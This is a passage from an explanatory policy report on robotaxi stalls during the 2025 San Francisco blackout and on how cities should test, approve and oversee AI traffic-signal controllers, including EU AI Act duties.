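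Smith argues that the definition needs a lower limit on what counts as an acceptable stop. "Level 4" is the industry's category for vehicles that can handle their own failures without a driver, and in his view a car arguably should not belong to it if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

In its letter, Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. But a car waiting in a long queue for help is still connected, and on 20 December some stayed at the junction until an answer came. A time limit could prevent this. After 30 seconds without an answer, the car would treat the connection as lost and leave the junction when it was safe. It would still need a place to stop, which would be hard to find if hundreds of cars were looking for kerb space on the same evening.

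When a car does not move, people at the scene have to deal with it. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. If remote staff cannot reposition the car, they can release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) similarly finds that in many of the incidents it reviews, first responders had to either obtain remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand.

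### Waymo's changes

Waymo says it has made two changes since the blackout that deal directly with the queue. A sudden rise in requests about failed signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests, though Waymo does not say by how much.

The alert might have saved a lot of time in December. Requests rose sharply at about 17:00, and the company suspended its service 55 minutes later. But the ambulance set off at 17:14, so even a suspension at 17:10 might not have cleared its route. A warning from the city or the utility could have come much earlier, because some signals had been dark since noon.

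Marking a region replaces hundreds of individual decisions with one. This is probably the most useful remedy, but a wrong instruction could affect hundreds of cars. One junction in the region may have a police officer in it, another may have its power back, and a third may cross a tram line. The instruction therefore needs a boundary, an expiry time and a list of exceptions. *When Stopping Fails* similarly argues that individual advice must take a form that the software can interpret safely and unambiguously.

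Removing a check could also make the cars less safe. If the software makes a wrong choice at one dark junction in a thousand, then 7,000 crossings would include about seven wrong choices, some of which an agent might have prevented. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and argued that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without that check.

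Human confirmation can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Remote assistants rushing through a long queue may make more such mistakes.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a different safeguard in its own letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available cars, adds staff or moves work to another centre. Taking cars out of service before requests for help queue up seems sensible when a storm develops slowly, but it helps less in a sudden blackout, when the cars are already at the junctions.

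### Disputes over numbers and responsibility

At a regulator's conference on 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that he declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline. Waymo released the main totals three weeks later, but said releasing them did not waive its claim to keep similar data confidential.

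San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo on 2 March. Sam Cooper, Waymo's manager for incident response, apologised and accepted full responsibility for the communication failures. The company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. SFCTA reports that Waymo would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it had per remote operator, or when it would have more capacity.

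Waymo's published figures of 3,000 cars and 70 remote agents on duty give a rough ratio of 43 cars per agent, though not every car is on the road at once. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, and no federal standard governs the work.

One supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, asked how the city could depend on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo replied that their location had played no part in December. The company's figures support this on transmission time. A signal takes about 0.25 seconds from abroad and 0.15 seconds from within the United States, a trivial difference when the queue lasts several minutes. The figures don't show whether agents abroad understand local conditions well enough.

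The city and Waymo agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. They disagree about what regulators should do. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for its rule-making. SFMTA asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to require each company to:

- write an emergency plan that suits the size of its fleet, and consult the affected public agencies about it;
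- give local authorities the number, duration and location of stops on request;
- test the plan with public agencies, in discussion exercises and on the road where the agencies want this;
- revise it when the fleet or service area grows.

The request for data matters most as a way to check the other requests. Waymo counts a 30-minute stop outside a fire station and a three-minute stop on a quiet street as one event each in its total. The city cannot plan around the bad locations without knowing where they are. The dispute was still open in November 2026, when Hatlestad (2026) complained in an opinion article, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, that the public still could not see where cars had stopped away from the kerb or for how long.

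### A thirty-second line and electronic boundaries

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave driverless car companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

City staff made 31 calls to the hotline that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them. If each call had been answered within 30 seconds, they would have spent at most 15 and a half minutes on hold in total. The load was small for a phone service, equivalent to one caller on the line half the time for about five hours. A few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered nearly every call promptly, as long as managers did not move them to the backlog of questions from cars.

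But a fast answer does not guarantee that the car will move. The city first called about the blocked ambulance at 17:28, and at 17:55 it was asking when the field team would arrive. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters get through to them. A useful standard would also limit the time until the road is clear and require enough field staff to meet that limit.

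The fire near Grant Avenue shows the limits of AB 1777's electronic boundaries, or geofences. At 17:32 and 17:37, the city sent messages to avoid the area, but by 17:43 a Waymo was blocking a fire engine there. The car may have entered after the messages were sent, or it may already have been stuck. A geofence can't clear a car that has already stalled inside it, even if the software responds immediately.

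The proposed AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would extend similar duties nationwide. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Congressman Kevin Mullin announced the bill in July 2026. It would require companies to give emergency staff a 24-hour hotline and response plans, create a process for officials to set geofences, and direct the federal road-safety agency to write emergency standards. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how companies work with first responders. The bill as announced gives public agencies no extra money, though their staff would need training.

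Planning can start locally. Supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to join the transportation authorities of San Francisco and neighbouring Contra Costa County in a federally funded project on emergency communication. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events.

### Later stalls

The stalls at the 4 July fireworks, described earlier, came three days after the deadline for the 30-second line. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some cars ran out of power in the heavy traffic around the Presidio, a large park, and needed towing. Another, carrying passengers, drove over a lit firework. Nobody was injured.

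The shared cause was congestion, and the cars' batteries ran down while they waited. Marking a region as blacked out would not have prevented this, and a remote assistant cannot help a car with an empty battery. The company would have to keep more charge in reserve in cars near a big event, or withdraw them before the crowd leaves.

In November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymos again stopped at junctions and on the road, including one in a flooded pedestrian crossing. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service at around 11:00 on 18 November. As in December 2025, cars had already blocked streets by then. Earlier in 2026, a Waymo had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. Stopping for water can therefore be the right choice,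 but the car still has to stop where others can get past.

That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded to the opposite kind of failure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it barred driverless Waymos from all the state's motorways on 11 November. Three had entered an active construction closure on US 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

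The motorway cases make the remedy for the blackout harder to judge. A car that proceeds more readily will block fewer dark junctions, but it may also drive into a street that workers or police have closed. Counting only stalls would miss this, so testers need to test the same version of the software in both kinds of situation.

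## Testing, approving and reviewing a system

A city that is about to buy signal software can watch it make millions of ordinary decisions, but may see only a few major disruptions a year. Officials therefore have to judge how the system handles emergencies mostly from simulations and drills. A sensible procedure is to write a list of events, test the system in simulation, run a trial in which it doesn't control the signals, and then introduce it gradually on the street. After that, staff review every real event.

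### What sixty clean rehearsals prove

Suppose a city rehearses 60 disruptions and the system passes every one. If the system's true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 60 passes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The city can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is much lower. Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

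With six major disruptions a year, the city would need ten years to see 60 real ones. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 events without a failure, or about 50 years, and the vendor will have replaced the software several times by then.

The rule also holds only if the events are independent and alike, and nobody changes the software in between. Sixty rehearsed crashes don't show how the system would handle a march. If the city splits its rehearsals evenly among crashes, blackouts, evacuations and marches, each kind gets 15, and the limit for each is 18%. A single failure in 60 raises the overall limit to about 8%.

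A computer can simulate thousands of disruptions in the time a city needs to organise one drill. If a controller handles 3,000 without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 0.1%, but only for disruptions as the simulator represents them. Suppose one real event in 20 includes something the simulator leaves out, such as a crowd that vehicle detectors don't register, and the controller fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit from the simulation. Another 3,000 runs would not reveal the problem, so the city would do better to spend its money on a more realistic simulator.

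### Agreeing on the events and the measures

Nguyen and colleagues define robust signal control as stable and efficient performance despite changes in demand, incidents, sensor failures and environmental disruptions. These four categories make good headings for a city's list, but the city should add events that change the goal, such as an ambulance on a call, and deliberate attacks. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) describes how American researchers showed at real junctions that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing.

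Each entry in the list of test events needs enough detail that the system could fail the test. An engineer can simulate "both lanes of the bridge closed for 40 minutes at 17:30, with a third of the nearby detectors dead", but "a crash" is too vague. The finished list defines what the vendor has promised, though it can't include events that nobody thought of.

The city also has to choose its measures before it sees any results. Mirjalili similarly argues that cities should decide what they want for the public before they choose the technology. Average delay is a poor measure because it can hide long delays for a few vehicles. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through a disrupted district. Under one controller, 980 of them lose 30 seconds and 20 lose 20 minutes, for an average of 53 seconds. Under another, every vehicle loses a minute. The first controller has the lower average, but one of the 20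 vehicles it delays for 20 minutes could be an ambulance.

The pass marks in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case delay | Average delay of the slowest 1% of travellers, including people on foot and cars still waiting to enter the area | No worse than under the present signals |
| Ambulance delay | Travel time minus the time on a clear road, for each journey | No journey loses more than 60 seconds |
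| Spillback | Number of blocked junctions multiplied by the minutes each stays blocked | Less than under a fixed-time plan |
| Time to handover | From the first abnormal reading until a person's command takes effect | Three minutes |
| Time to recover | From the reopening of the road until queues stay near their usual length for 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

The table's first measure uses the slowest 1% of vehicles because a result based on the single worst vehicle would depend too much on chance. Measuring time to recover requires longer simulations than researchers usually run. In T-REX, which tests controllers with random blockages, an incident can start as late as minute 40 of the simulated hour. A blockage of average length that starts after minute 26 is still there when the run ends, so the run doesn't include the recovery.

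### Simulating events the vendor has not seen

The city should first check that the simulator can reproduce past events. Engineers can simulate a real closure from last year with the signal settings used at the time, then compare the simulated queues with the recorded ones. If the real queue reached the third junction but the simulated one stopped at the first, the simulator is not accurate enough for testing a new controller. A good match for one closure is only weak evidence that the simulator would be accurate for an evacuation.

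Some simulation settings, such as the share of drivers who follow a diversion sign, have no reliable data behind them. Engineers should simulate each event with low, middle and high values for these settings. This shows whether the city's decision depends on an uncertain value, as it would if the new controller beat the old one only when 60% of drivers obeyed the sign.

The city should keep some types of event entirely out of training and tuning so that it can use them for the test. It might let the vendor train on crashes and stadium traffic but hold back marches and evacuations. This comes closer than any other step to measuring how the software handles an unfamiliar event. The test works only once, because a vendor that sees the results and adjusts the controller before trying again has used the held-back events for tuning.

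It would also make little sense for a city with marches every month to install a controller that has never trained on one. One way to avoid this is to train four versions, each without one of the four event types, and test each version on the type it missed. The vendor then trains a fifth version on everything, and the city installs that one. The four tests are evidence about the vendor's training method, not about the installed version itself. The hidden events also come from the officials who wrote the list, so events that nobody imagined remain untested.

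### Running beside the existing controller

In a parallel run, the software receives live data and records what it would do while the existing controller runs the signals, so the city risks almost nothing. Staff can check whether the data arrives on time, how often the software raises false alarms, and whether its fallback would have taken over at sensible moments. They can also look for strange choices, such as a third long green in a row for an approach where nothing is moving.

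A parallel run cannot measure the delay the software would have caused or saved, because the existing controller still sets the signals. Suppose the software would have given the north approach 40 seconds of green and the existing controller gives it 20. The software's next decision then starts from a queue that its own choice might have cleared. After a few such differences, the software is responding to traffic that would not have arisen under its own control, and engineers have to go back to the simulator to estimate the result.

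The length of the parallel run also matters. If the software makes a decision every ten seconds, 90 days of parallel running produce nearly 780,000 decisions at each junction. But at six major disruptions a year, those 90 days include only one or two on average, and there is a 23% chance that they include none. A full year almost always includes at least one, though probably not one of each kind.

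### Opening the system junction by junction

The first live junction should have room for a queue and no hospital or fire station nearby. The City of Moreton Bay in Queensland has chosen a similarly cautious start. Mirjalili reports that it planned to test what he calls Australia's first AI-powered traffic lights later in 2026, at a junction of two suburban roads in Petrie, north of Brisbane.

A trial at one junction is enough to find wiring faults, confused drivers and pedestrians who wait too long, but far too small to test emergencies. If a city has 600 signals and six disruptions a year that each affect 20 of them, a given junction is affected once every five years on average. A single junction also cannot show whether the software keeps the queue there short by sending cars to the next junction faster than that one can clear them. The second stage should therefore be a group of adjacent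 junctions instead of several isolated ones.

The city should write down beforehand what would make it go back a stage, for example two unexplained fallbacks in a week or an ambulance held for over a minute. Otherwise, people may argue after each bad result about whether it was exceptional. Similar junctions that stay on the old control system can serve as a comparison group.

### Rehearsing the handover

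A handover drill should include the people who would take part in a real handover, including police officers, ambulance and fire dispatchers, and the control-room staff on the night shift. The city can run a simulated emergency on the operators' real console without putting anyone on the street at risk. The drill can reveal that a phone number is out of date, that the police use a different name for a junction, or that two people each think the other is in charge.

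Drills tend to be too easy. Operators who know a drill is coming pay more attention than they would at four in the morning, and organisers like to test one problem at a time. Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to take over a junction and the limit is three minutes. A drill with one junction would meet the limit, but if ten junctions need help at once and two operators are on duty, the last handover ends after seven and a half minutes. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's hotline had to handle repeated calls while many cars were stuck, which a single test call would not have rehearsed.

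Even a demanding drill cannot reproduce the confusion of a real fire or show how staff will behave after the software has run for three years without needing their intervention.

### Reviewing real events

A city can learn far more from a real disruption than from a simulated one, so it should review every real disruption, including those it handled well. If staff study only failures, they cannot tell whether a delayed alarm caused a failure or is just as common when things go well. Reviewers need a single timeline of the sensor readings, the software's choices, the emergency calls and the operators' commands. For the Palisades Fire, the fire department's log and the vehicle speeds come from different organisations, and the late evacuation order is much easier to understand with the two side by side.

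Engineers can then replay the event in the simulator with the old controller, the new one and a fixed plan. They can do this only if someone saved the readings and the exact software version. A replay that does not match what happened on the street is also useful, because it exposes a fault in the simulator that also affected the original acceptance tests.

A review explains one event and cannot establish how often similar events will go wrong. Each of its recommendations needs a deadline and someone responsible for carrying it out. After any change to the software, the city should repeat the simulations, because the earlier results came from a version no longer in use.

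### When European law treats signal software as high-risk

In the European Union, part of this procedure will become a legal duty for some systems. The AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, explains that these components are included because their failure could put people's lives and health at risk. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it excludes fixed timetables and probably max-pressure control, but it does cover learned controllers.

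It is not entirely clear whether adaptive signals count as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk. They also list a control system that gives some road users priority, because a malfunction could cause gridlock or obstruct ambulances. Under the draft, a platform that only analyses traffic and does not directly trigger changes is not high-risk.

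Under the draft, the software counts only if a member state has identified the road authority or operator using it as a critical entity under a separate law on resilience. Two neighbouring cities could therefore run the same controller while only one of them has the full duties. Under the draft, assessors are also to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet, which a vendor might cite as a backup, does not help an ambulance stuck in a queue.

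Two months after the draft appeared, the EU changed the definition through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A system still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if a vendor argues that it only optimises delay.

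A learned controller that sets the lights for a designated authority probably meets that second test. The definition does not settle whether it is a malfunction when the software works exactly as designed but makes a harmful choice, as in the example of the march. The Commission's guidelines will not settle this either, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the final version of the guidelines.

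The duties for road traffic systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system that enters service before the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that installs a controller in the summer of 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the duties apply. It is unclear whether retraining the controller every few months would count as a significant change.

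### What Articles 14 and 15 require

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. For traffic signals, the safe state is usually a stored fixed-time plan rather than dark or flashing lights, unless an evacuation or a closed street makes that plan harmful.

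Article 14 sets no time limit for a handover and no minimum number of operators. A console with a working override button could satisfy much of the article on paper, even if one person must watch 300 junctions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to check such oversight in practice. Measured drills seem a good start because they test whether people can use the button in time.

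Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In its compliance summary, *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS asks whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Neither item specifies whether 10% or 40% of a city's detectors should fail in the test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the Act's legal terms with those used in machine-learning research, which would help engineers work out how to test whether a system is "robust".

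Technical standards should eventually supply such details, and a system that follows them will count as compliant with the requirements they cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how providers manage quality. The new application dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the other standards aren't ready.

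### American guidance and contract terms

The federal and Californian documents described earlier deal mainly with the signals and the people who run them. An agency could follow all their advice on manual control, record-keeping and planning for failures without ever testing a learned controller on an evacuation. The EU's approach sets more requirements for the software's behaviour, but the agency must work out the numerical values itself.

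A contract can fill the gap in either place. Delhi plans to build its new traffic system in stages, for which the police proposal set numbers of corridors and junctions. The city could also make payment for the second stage depend on results from the first, such as ambulance delay on the equipped corridors. Other useful terms would be:

- The vendor tells the city about every update, and the city can repeat its tests before the update goes live.
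- The city owns the records of what the software received and chose, and can give them to outside reviewers.
- Staff can return to the old control at any time without a penalty.
- The vendor keeps back part of its staff for drills and for the first hours of a major event.

Cities can borrow some contract wording from European law. When another organisation takes over legal responsibility for a high-risk system, for example by substantially changing it, the amended Act generally requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give access for testing. A city can ask for the same when it first buys the software. The Commission's draft also notes that a critical entity can require compliance with the Act in its contract without revealing that it is one.

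### Whether the duties are worth the delay

The argument for legal duties is that buyers cannot easily assess the risk themselves. Vendors report average delay because it is easy to measure and usually improves, and a city may not discover a weakness until an emergency or other abrupt event exposes it. A small town has no team to build a simulator and write hidden tests. If every vendor must document how its system fails, each town does not have to find out alone. The people harmed by a failure, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance, also had no say in the purchase.

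One argument against waiting is that a city gives up benefits in the meantime. Mirjalili cites a pilot in Pittsburgh that cut travel time by 25% and waiting by 40%. If the saving that the operator reported at six sites in the Tees Valley held at 100 junctions, drivers would lose about 83,000 hours for each year of delay. Another argument is that the new system is unfairly held to a higher standard, since nobody requires the old timetable to pass an evacuation test, which it might well fail.

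Industry bodies have pressed for lighter rules. In an open letter, the traffic-management group of ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, asked the EU to distinguish advisory tools from autonomous systems with safety-critical effects. However, an operator who approves every recommendation without checking it turns an advisory tool into something close to an autonomous one. Euronews (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed the narrower definition of high-risk and that consumer advocates were suspicious of it.

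Much of the delay is avoidable, because most of the steps can run while the city is still installing detectors and training staff. The city could also let a system control the signals on ordinary days once it has passed its simulations and its parallel run. Until the system passed the harder tests, a stored plan or an operator would have to take over in any declared emergency. Drivers would get most of the benefit early. This arrangement doesn't cover the first few minutes of an emergency, before anybody declares it, so the city would still need to test how the system behaves then.
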